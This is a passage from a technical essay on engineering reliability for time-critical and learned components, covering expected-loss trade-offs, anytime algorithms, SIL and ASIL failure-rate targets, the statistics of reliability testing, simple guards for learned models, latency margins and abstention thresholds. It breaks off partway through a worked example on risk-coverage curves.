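If losses add up, the number of uses does not change the break-even point. Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* gives such a sum for a machine that faces many problems. For each type of problem, he adds the value of the machine's default action to the net gain from computing something better, then multiplies the total by how often the problem occurs. He assumes that the problems are independent, so a failure on one does not affect the others.

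This assumption fails if a single failure can shut down the whole operation. Suppose a regulator would ground the fleet after one unsafe landing. The operator then needs to know the chance of getting through every emergency without one. The fast selector is 99% reliable and the slow one is 99.99% reliable, a difference of less than one percentage point in a single emergency. Over 1,000 emergencies, the fast selector has about a 0.004% chance of never picking an unsafe site, while the slow one has about a 90% chance.

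The figures for 1,000 uses assume independent failures, although a selector's unsafe picks may well cluster in conditions such as snow.

The comparison changes when a single attempt must succeed. Suppose the drone is making one flight to deliver a transplant organ, which will be useless unless it reaches a proper landing site. No later success can make up for a failure, and a parachute descent is now as bad as a crash, so only the chance of a safe landing matters. The fast selector succeeds 97% of the time and the slow one 85%, so the operator should use the fast one.

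### When further computation is worth the delay

With a hard deadline, an answer keeps its full value until the cutoff and then loses it all. Often the value declines gradually instead, which researchers call *time-dependent utility*. In share trading or a fighting game, for example, every fraction of a second may matter. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that giving up some quality for speed could improve results in both. Their method for balancing speed and quality raised the win rate in Street Fighter by up to 80% and daily trading returns by up to 26.5%. The best balance differed between tasks.

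Horvitz values a computation by weighing the improvement in the answer against the drawbacks of computing it, including delay. A system should keep computing only while the expected improvement outweighs those drawbacks. He notes that under severe time pressure, a general default can be worth more than a computed answer.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman later applied this rule to a medical emergency in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989). In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator immediately because her heart may stop. If she is not, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. Her doctors should use the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly withholding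 it were nine times as bad as wrongly using it, the threshold would be 10%.

A program can calculate this probability gradually by narrowing an upper and a lower bound. In a typical case, on a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. Once both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, further computation makes the probability more precise but cannot change the treatment, and the delay could kill the patient. Horvitz and colleagues found in their sample cases that the decision could be clear well before the program finished.

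*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a program that can stop at any moment and still give a useful answer. Under the paper's definition, such a program can also pause and resume with almost no overhead, and its answers improve in a regular way with time. A one-shot procedure, by contrast, gives no answer until it finishes.

Dean and Boddy give the example of a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. If the belt always moves at about the same speed, designers can tune a one-shot procedure to the time available and add a default for the rare occasions when it is late. If the speed varies a lot, an anytime algorithm does better because it can use whatever time it has. But Horvitz notes that methods that produce useful partial results usually take longer to reach a complete answer.

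The drone's slow selector is a one-shot procedure. A hypothetical anytime version starts with a site that has a 1% chance of being unsafe, and halves that chance with every half-second of checking. If an unsafe landing is as bad as 100 parachute descents, the initial risk is as bad as one descent. The first half-second of checking reduces that risk by the equivalent of 0.5 of a descent, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.125 and the fourth by 0.0625. If each half-second of delay is as bad as 0.1 of a descent, because the drone is sinking and can reach fewer sites, the drone should check for 1.5 seconds and then land. If an unsafe landing is as bad as 1,000 descents, each reduction is ten times larger, and the drone should use the full 2 seconds.

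When several problems compete for one processor, Dean and Boddy give the next slice of time to the problem where it adds the most value. This works when the gains from further computation diminish and the values of separate answers can be added together. They admit that allocating time becomes much harder when the right response to one event depends on the response to another. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveys ways to control systems made of several anytime algorithms, where time spent on one part may leave less for the next.

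Working out what to compute next also takes time. One shortcut is to value each step of computation as if the system had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that this assumption does not hold in general. For example, two checks might each be worthless alone but change the decision together. Even so, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions.

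Language models that reason before answering behave more like one-shot procedures. When Wen and colleagues cut off DeepSeek R1's reasoning at a fixed length, it usually produced no useful action and scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. They then ran a quick model alongside a slow one and let the quick model read the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Under the tightest time limit, the pair scored 0.58, while the slow model alone scored 0.05. Unfinished reasoning can therefore be useful if something else turns it into an action.

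Another approach is to train the model to judge when to stop reasoning. So far, the evidence for this comes from two simple games, Frogger and Snake. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained agents on versions of these games in which play continues while the agent decides on a move. Their agents earned 33% more reward on average than the best alternative without such training, and 55% more on tasks unlike those in training.

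Dean and Boddy also assume that more deliberation never makes an answer worse, which may be untrue of language models. Barazandeh and colleagues found no detectable improvement when they raised Haiku's thinking effort from low to high, although its slowest answers took 14.2 seconds instead of 8.6. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (Teo, 2026) reports a test on 44 supplier invoices with no deadline. The most expensive system resolved 40 of them and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Teo attributes the difference to the stronger model's hesitation over possible duplicates. But if two equally good systems disagreed on four invoices, one of them would be right on all four one time in eight, so the test is only weak evidence that deliberation did harm.

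### Averages and hard limits

Expected loss treats an unsafe landing as equivalent to a large enough number of parachute descents. At the break-even of 13, the two selectors have the same expected loss, but about 87% of the fast selector's loss comes from unsafe landings, while 99% of the slow selector's comes from parachute descents. An operator who would go bankrupt after one unsafe landing has good reason to prefer the slow selector, because it could not stay in business to benefit from a good average. The same applies to any irreversible failure, such as a death.

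Setting the prices is also difficult. If an unsafe landing could injure a bystander, reasonable people's estimates of its cost might differ by a factor of a thousand, and the calculation can't show which estimate is right.

Alternatively, the designer can set a hard limit on severe failures, rule out every component that exceeds it, and choose among the rest by expected loss. A limit of one unsafe landing per 1,000 emergencies rules out the fast selector without anyone having to put a price on an injury. The limit also makes it harder for a designer under pressure to justify the faster component by adjusting the prices.

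A hard limit still implies a trade-off between lateness and unsafe landings, even if nobody states it. Under this limit, the operator would keep the slow selector even if it were late 90% of the time. It would then cause 880 more parachute descents per 1,000 emergencies than the fast selector, or about 89 for each unsafe landing avoided. An operator who objects to this number must think that an unsafe landing is less bad than 89 descents. Working out this ratio is therefore a useful check on a limit.

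The limit also has to cover harm from lateness. Suppose that 1% of parachute descents end as badly as an unsafe landing. The slow selector's total risk then rises from 0.01% to 0.16%, which exceeds the 0.1% limit. The fast selector and opening the parachute at once each carry a total risk of about 1%. No option meets the limit, so the operator must ground the drone, improve the parachute or accept more risk. If more than about 7.6% of descents ended that badly, the fast selector would have the lowest total risk. A limit that counted only unsafe picks would still rule it out, and would cause more severe failures than it prevented.

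## Failure-rate targets and the testing needed to meet them

A hard limit on severe failures is useful only if someone can show that a component meets it. Safety engineers express such limits as numerical targets, which become stricter as the possible harm grows. For the worst failures, the targets are so strict that no realistic amount of testing can confirm that a component meets them.

### From severity to a number

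IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the standard's target failure ranges for each level. These ranges apply to the average probability of failure on demand for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as a home smoke alarm, and to dangerous failures per hour for systems that act more often or continuously.

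| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A system that has to act once a year and fails one time in 10,000 will fail about once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

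To choose a level for a low-demand system, engineers first decide how often they could tolerate the accident it prevents, which depends on how severe the accident would be. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces guidance from the standard's publisher, then divides this rate by the rate of demands:

probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate / demand rate

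Suppose a control system lets the pressure in a tank rise too high once every ten years, and the owner can tolerate one explosion every 50,000 years. The relief system can then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3. This calculation holds only if the relief system fails independently of the control system. If one in a hundred of the control system's failures also disabled the relief system, perhaps because both use the same pressure sensor, the tank would explode about once every 1,000 years.

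In civil aviation, the target for a catastrophic failure is less than one per billion flight hours. Regulators' guidance allows "hazardous" failures up to once per 10 million hours and "major" ones up to once per 100,000. Regulators based the catastrophic target on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with aircraft systems causing about a tenth of them. They therefore allowed one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours and divided that among an assumed 100 ways aircraft systems could fail catastrophically.

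Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that if one critical system just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure of that system over 30 years. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

### Dividing a target among components

Dividing a failure-rate target among components gives each one a stricter target. If a system needs all ten of its components to work and may fail once per 100 million hours, each component may fail only once per billion hours. Redundancy allows looser targets, since two independent components that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million.

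ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets designers use redundancy to meet safety requirements. It grades these requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure could cause it, and whether the driver could prevent it. For ASIL D, the strictest grade, random hardware faults must violate the requirement less than once per 100 million hours. The standard sets no such rate for software but requires more rigorous development methods at higher grades.

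A designer can split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. Both can meet ASIL B, one can meet ASIL C and the other ASIL A, or one can meet ASIL D and the other only ordinary quality management. The last option is useful for a learned component that nobody can show to be safe enough on its own.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a component gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its probability of failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

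(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, testers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the component fails no more than about one time in 1,000. For a component that runs continuously, the exponential law gives the same result with hours in place of trials.

A low-demand system would need about 30 failure-free trials to reach SIL 1 and ten times as many for each further level, up to 30,000 for SIL 4. A continuous system would need about 34 years of failure-free running for SIL 1, also rising tenfold with each level, to 34,000 years for SIL 4. Confirming aviation's target of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testers can split these hours among many copies of a component, but the total stays the same.

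Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a *Bayesian* method, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. An observer with no prior knowledge of a program sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can expect an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but can be 95% confident of only about the next 53. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already seen a billion.

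### Finding and fixing faults

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to flight software at NASA. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. Ten continuously running copies of a system that just met this target would average about 114,000 years per failure.

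Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the program improves as testing continues. Butler and Finelli therefore also examined *reliability growth models*, which estimate a program's current failure rate from the trend in its earlier failures. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after testers had removed one bug and less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

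The returns from testing diminish because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

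### Demonstrating the safety of automated cars

Matching the safety of human drivers is a less demanding target than aviation's, but it is still hard to test. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

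Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate would have to be based on about 96 deaths. Showing an improvement on human drivers is harder still. If the cars were 20% safer, a test of 5 billion miles would have only an even chance of showing any improvement. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the cars were only 5% safer.

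Less severe failures are easier to measure because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that an automated car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. But a low crash rate is only indirect evidence of a low death rate. An automated car might avoid the minor collisions that human drivers often have, yet occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at high speed.

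A larger fleet would finish the testing sooner. Driving at the same speed for the same hours, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 11 billion in about 17 years. But a company is unlikely to build that many cars before it has permission to carry passengers, which means much of the evidence will be collected after release. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies before widespread use, and regulations that can change as evidence accumulates.

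### How a model update discards the evidence

These miles support a single bound on the cars' failure rate only if that rate stays the same, and a software update may change it. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that such statistical guarantees apply only to the configuration tested. A language model's configuration can include its instructions and tools as well as its weights.

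Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. Even after a successful repair, testers have to run the program for a long time without a failure from the fix to be confident that it is at least as reliable as before. Engineers who change a few lines of conventional code can sometimes show that the rest of the program will behave as before. This is much harder for a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input.

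If a supplier replaces a model every seven weeks, 1,000 test rigs running throughout that time without a failure would accumulate about 1.18 million hours. The rule of three would bound the failure rate at about 2.6 per million hours, which meets only SIL 1 for a continuous system. Showing that the model meets aviation's target before the next replacement would take about 2.6 million rigs.

Rerunning the old tests on a new model can reveal failures that the previous model avoided. But if the developers have used those tests to correct or train the model, passing them is only weak evidence of how it will perform on unfamiliar inputs. The tester needs a fresh sample to apply the rule of three again.

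### Ways to reduce the testing

A developer's record on earlier products can give some initial confidence in a new one. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced n successful products and no failures. If an observer knows nothing else about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone has established that they all met their targets.

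*Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such confidence with test results while assuming as little as possible. Suppose that the assessor initially believes with probability θ that a component has no dangerous faults. The method then assumes the worst about everything else, which here means that a faulty component would fail at a rate only just above the target, λ, where testing is least likely to reveal it. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the component meets the target is at least

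θ / (θ + (1 − θ) exp(−λT))

If θ is 90%, the assessor can reach 95% confidence after about 0.75/λ hours, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. For aviation's target, that still means 750 million hours. If θ is 50%, the assessor needs 2.9/λ hours, almost the same as under the rule of three.

The method depends on believing that the system may have no dangerous faults at all, and few people would believe this of a language model. One failure during testing would disprove it and reduce the guaranteed probability to zero. An assessor could instead start with confidence that the failure rate is well below the target, but this would need evidence that good development practice doesn't easily provide. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good practice is evidence that a program has no faults, not that it has any particular failure rate.

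Simulation on fast computers allows many more tests than real-world operation does. It helps most with components that rarely have to act, because testers can skip the waiting time. Butler and Finelli describe a system that receives one input a month but can process ten test inputs per second. Sixteen days of simulated tests could establish a level of reliability that would otherwise take over a million years to test. But they add that systems that rarely receive inputs usually take longer to process each one, and testers also have to check whether each answer is correct.

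As simulated tests become easier to run, the quality of the simulator matters more relative to the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they asked whether testers could completely trust the test equipment and the program that judged the answers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator leaves out some condition, such as low sun on a wet road, that would make a component fail once in 100,000 hours. That possibility alone adds one failure per 10 million hours to the expected failure rate, which is 100 times aviation's target. Running the same simulator for more hours would not reduce this added risk.

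With a language model, evaluators can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt without waiting for one to appear, for example by adding up the probabilities the model assigns to particular harmful replies. They can then look at how this probability varies between prompts and extrapolate to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance, and one in 10,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold drop in frequency comes with a tenfold rise in risk, so common prompts and rare ones contribute about equally to the total. If the pattern holds for all prompts, about half of all harmful answers will come from prompts rarer than one in 10,000, and a test of 10,000 prompts would provide almost no direct evidence about these.

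The method depends on the pattern continuing beyond the test and on users sending the same mix of prompts as the evaluators did. It also misses harmful answers that the evaluators did not think to look for. Butler and Finelli warn more generally that a model of software failures that works at moderate reliability may not work at very high reliability, and that no feasible experiment can check whether it does. Estimates of AI agents' 99% time horizons have the same problem.

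### How current rules admit learned components

Regulators and standards bodies have mostly responded by asking for other kinds of evidence, as aviation did for conventional software decades ago. The guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993 gave no numerical target for software errors because no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. It called instead for good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient to show that the software was as reliable as the aircraft required.

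Under IEC 61508, the safety integrity level (SIL) determines both the permitted failure rate and how rigorous the development must be, as Omron explains. However, Littlewood and Strigini found in 2011 that users of the standard still disagreed about what failure rate they could claim after following the practices for a given SIL. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another states that such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

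For cars, three further documents address problems that ISO 26262 leaves open:

- ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any fault, for instance because a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Developers have to search for conditions that cause such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components, including the data used for training and testing.
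- UL 4600 asks the developer of an autonomous vehicle for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and for measurements in service that could show the argument to be wrong.

None of the three sets a single failure rate that every learned component must meet. The developer has to justify a target for the particular vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive.

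European aviation guidance starts with how work is divided between people and machines. According to Tan, a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, covers AI that assists a person and AI that works with one as part of a team. It also sets out a process for checking how developers train a model and verify the result. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983/ED-324). Tan reports that it was still a draft in October 2026.

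Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, see a common pattern in aviation guidance and spacecraft research. A learned component works within hard limits, an independently designed monitor checks it, and a person supervises. Their company builds such a system, so they have an interest in this reading. They acknowledge that their sources, which include draft standards and research papers, are not a single set of certification rules.

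Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical minimum. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Cars and civil aircraft come under separate EU legislation.

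### Giving the critical duty to a simpler component

A designer who cannot show that a learned component meets its target can ask whether the target needs to be so strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. In 2011 they suggested that some systems could enter service with looser requirements, provided people openly treated this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

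If the target can't be relaxed, the designer can change which component must meet it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, advise designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A learned component's failure rate is often such a quantity.

Testing the seven-week model on 1,000 rigs bounded its failure rate at about 2.6 per million hours, which is 2,600 times the aviation target. Suppose a simple guard stops the model's dangerous actions and misses no more than one in 2,600 of them. Together, the model and guard would meet the target. By the rule of three, testers could confirm the guard's miss rate with fewer than 8,000 failure-free trials, instead of testing the model for 3 billion hours. Each result has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true is at least 90%.

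The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the model's real failures. If fog causes most of those failures and also blinds the guard, the guard could pass its trials and still miss most of the dangerous actions. When the supplier replaces the model, testers don't have to start over, because the guard's design stays the same, but they still have to check whether the new model fails in situations the old trials did not cover.

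British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s limited how much reliability a designer could claim for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good its developers thought it was. The protection system at the Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, so a designer relying on software would also need an independent system that failed no more than once in 1,000. Confirming that rate takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

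The simpler component must be simple enough to test or analyse thoroughly. A guard that limits a drone's speed needs little more than a speed measurement and a comparison with the limit. A guard that must decide whether a shape in the road is a pedestrian has to solve much the same perception problem as the component it checks, and may need a learned model too. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection to proposals to replace complex software with hardware. If the task is complex, the replacement may be just as hard to validate, and simplifying it usually means giving up some of what the system can do.

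## Margins in time, confidence and operating conditions

Another way to reduce the harm from failures is to use a component well within its limits. Structural engineers do this with a *factor of safety*, which is the load at which a part fails divided by the largest load they expect it to carry. In aircraft structures the factor is usually 1.5, so a part expected to carry at most 100 tonnes must withstand 150.

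### Why factors of safety work for structures

How safe a structure is depends on how much its load and strength vary, as well as on its safety factor. Suppose a steel rod carries 100 kilonewtons on average and breaks at 150 on average, which gives a safety factor of 1.5. If load and strength are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10, the load exceeds the strength about one time in 5,000. If the standard deviation of the strength is 30 instead, the factor is still 1.5, but the rod breaks about one time in 18. Engineers can choose a sensible factor because they can measure loads and strengths, including how much they vary.

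Steel also usually bends before it breaks, which lets engineers extrapolate from moderate loads to slightly higher ones and gives inspectors a chance to notice damage. Glass breaks with little warning, so engineers use larger safety factors for it.

Learned components often have neither advantage. No single number describes the load an image places on a vision network, and a small change can make the network fail abruptly. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour.

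Robots can fail just as abruptly. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, all three succeeded about 97% of the time with objects in their usual places. When a basket and a plate started from other positions in the same scenes and stayed almost still, one model, GR00T N1.7, succeeded only 52% of the time at dropping a package into the basket and 56% at setting a bowl on the plate. Another, π0.5, still succeeded at least 93% of the time, although the two models had scored about the same in the usual layout.

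Designers can still keep a reserve in quantities that they can measure, such as time.

### Average, tail and worst-case response times

An average response time is a poor guide to whether a component will meet its deadline. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) describes a server that typically responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more one time in 100. If the slow responses take exactly one second, the average is only about 20 milliseconds. But a request that must wait for 100 such servers will take at least a second 63% of the time, because a single slow server delays the whole request.

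Engineers measure *tail latency*, the response time that only a small share of responses exceed. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a set of speed tests for AI in cars, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks. A stricter percentile would need more samples, and the benchmark's developers wanted a test to take about a day rather than weeks. At the 99.9th percentile, a system that processes ten frames a second will still exceed the measured latency about once every 100 seconds.

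For a hard deadline, designers need an upper bound on the *worst-case execution time*, the longest time a program can take on given hardware. As Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, this bound is hard to find for processors with features such as caches. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor, so the same instruction can be fast or slow depending on what ran before it.

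In one method, which resembles a factor of safety, engineers run the program on representative inputs, take the longest time they observe and add, for example, 20%. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, a guide from Hamburg University of Technology, calls this "highly unsafe" because the inputs may not include the worst case. The alternative is static analysis, which calculates an upper bound on the running time from the program's code and a model of the processor.

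Measurements of AI hardware support the warning. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) timed the same image network on several processors for up to 100,000 frames. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the slowest frame took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as the median, depending on the power setting and the trial. An engineer who saw only the ratio of 1.1 and added 20% would allow less than a third of the time needed for the slowest frame in the worst trial. The slowest frame took 23.6 times as long as the median on one data-centre processor, but no more than 1.5 times as long on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a task.

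The choice of model also affects how much running time varies. Que and colleagues compared two networks that map the space around a car, both of which save time by not processing every point in it. The standard deviation of running time was 27.5% of the mean for SparseOcc, whose workload depends on the scene, and 1.1% for OPUS, which does a fixed amount of work. A system with predictable timing can still be too slow. The researchers' complete network took about 1.3 seconds per frame on the FPGA, against a target of 0.1 seconds.

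### The latest safe moment to hand over

If a component may be late or wrong, the system needs enough time left for a backup to take over. The latest safe moment to start this process is

latest safe moment = deadline − detection time − backup time

where detection time is how long a monitor takes to notice the failure, and backup time is how long the backup takes to act.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, and can brake at 8 m/s². Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network…*, give the stopping distance as

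d = v²/2a + vL

where v is the speed, a the deceleration and L the delay before braking. The braking itself takes 56 metres, and every 100 milliseconds of delay adds another 3 metres.

If a stationary lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead, the car can travel 44 metres before it has to brake, so the brakes must be on within 1.46 seconds. This deadline already allows for the 3.75 seconds the car takes to stop. If the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to notice that the main planner has failed, and the backup needs 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes, this process must begin no later than 0.96 seconds after the lorry appears.

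All these times have to be worst cases. A planner with a median response time of 100 milliseconds and the Jetson Orin's worst ratio could take 440 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 13 metres instead of 3. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 113 metres to stop, and the latest safe moment passes before the lorry comes into view.

Some recent driving models are much too slow for this situation. *FactorDrive* (2026) describes a model that reasons in several steps before choosing a path. It took an average of 3.46 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor. In that time the car would travel 104 metres and hit the lorry.

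### When a more accurate model does worse

A slow perception model can describe an image accurately, but the scene may have changed by the time it finishes. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) demonstrated this in *Towards Streaming Perception* with detectors that find cars, pedestrians and other objects in street video. For each frame, they compared the latest available result with where the objects were at that moment. The most accurate detector scored 38.0 out of 100 when its 700-millisecond delay was ignored, but only 6.2 when it was counted. The fastest detector took 31 milliseconds and scored 6.0. The best score with delay counted was 12.0, from a detector that took 57 milliseconds. A designer who required the detector to finish before the next frame, which arrived every 33 milliseconds, would have ruled it out.

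Predicting how objects would move during the delay, along with better scheduling, raised the best score to 17.8 and made a slower detector, which took 93 milliseconds, the best choice. But a prediction that assumes a particular delay may fail if the delay changes. *DaDe* (2022) notes that a later system, trained to predict exactly one frame ahead, could collapse when processing took longer than a frame.

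Newer studies measure how delay affects actions. Weng and Yun used a network to drive a simulated car through two towns. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 92% of its routes. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8% and crashed in at least 83% of runs. Each setting had only 12 runs, but such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Extrapolating from the results at 100 milliseconds would not have predicted it.

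Lower image resolution reduces delay, but it made Weng and Yun's simulated car run more red lights, because traffic lights are small. It had little effect on lane keeping. The car ran 42 red lights when it used low resolution throughout, and 15 when it switched to full resolution near traffic lights. The simulation supplied the lights' positions, which a real car would have to get from a map.

With robot arms, the effect of delay depends on the task. When targets moved at 10 centimetres a second, Wen, Xu and colleagues found that a 100-millisecond delay reduced π0.5's success at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. Setting the bowl down needs more precision, since the tolerance is 3 centimetres and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds.

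They also found that delay makes a task harder much as a faster target does. By the formula they fitted for π0.5, pausing for 100 milliseconds to compute makes the plate task about as hard as it would be with no delay and a plate moving 46% faster, or 92% faster for a 200-millisecond pause. A designer could therefore estimate how much delay a robot can tolerate by testing it on faster targets. The formula's predictions for π0.5 were typically off by about six percentage points, but it described GR00T less well.

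Delay may cancel some of the advantage of larger models. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enlarged the vision-language part of a robot's model from 2 to 8 billion parameters. The delay rose from 132 to 243 milliseconds, and success in simulation fell from 66.4% to 62.7%. The researchers, most of whom work for the robot maker XPENG, then ran a small action network continuously while the large model worked in the background. This let the robot update its actions every 50 milliseconds regardless of the large model's size, and success ranged from 65.5% to 69.5%. With 250 attempts per setting, differences of up to about eight points could be due to chance, so the improvement in success is less certain than the improvement in speed.

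Software can also correct for delay. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four methods on simulated robot tasks. Without correction, success fell from about 61% to 10–12% when the model's information was 20 control steps old. A small added network that adjusted every action to the latest image kept success at about 58%. The method that did best with no delay, at about 75%, fell to about 20%. Agouzoul estimates that a common robot model would run two steps behind on the robot itself and 13 steps behind on a remote server with a slow connection. Designers should therefore compare methods at the delay they expect in use.

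A small model built for one task may avoid the problem. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), language models took 0.65 to 13.3 seconds to choose each move in a shooting game, while a small network took 31 milliseconds and played better. But the small network also had the advantage of being trained for that game.

### Chow's rule and the decision to abstain

A component can keep a different kind of margin by refusing to answer when its confidence is below a threshold, which is known as *abstention*. Chow's rule, after the computer scientist C. K. Chow, gives the best threshold. Suppose that an error costs E, abstaining costs A and a correct answer costs nothing. If the component is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)E on average. It should therefore answer only if (1 − p)E is no more than A, or

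p ≥ 1 − A/E

If an error is 50 times as bad as deferring to a person, the component should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. A deadline can change this threshold by changing what happens when the component abstains. If nobody can respond in time and abstaining becomes ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. For the drone in the landing example, abstaining means opening the parachute. If an unsafe landing is as bad as 100 parachute descents, the site selector should choose a site only when the site is at least 99% likely to be safe.

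Evaluators can see the effect of different thresholds by ranking a component's answers by confidence and drawing a *risk-coverage curve*. The curve plots the error rate among the answers that the component would give against the share of cases it would answer. ("Coverage" in this name means the share answered. For backups, it means the share of failures that the system detects and hands over successfully.)

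In an invented example, a component would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all. The penalty is 50 for an error and 1 for a deferral.

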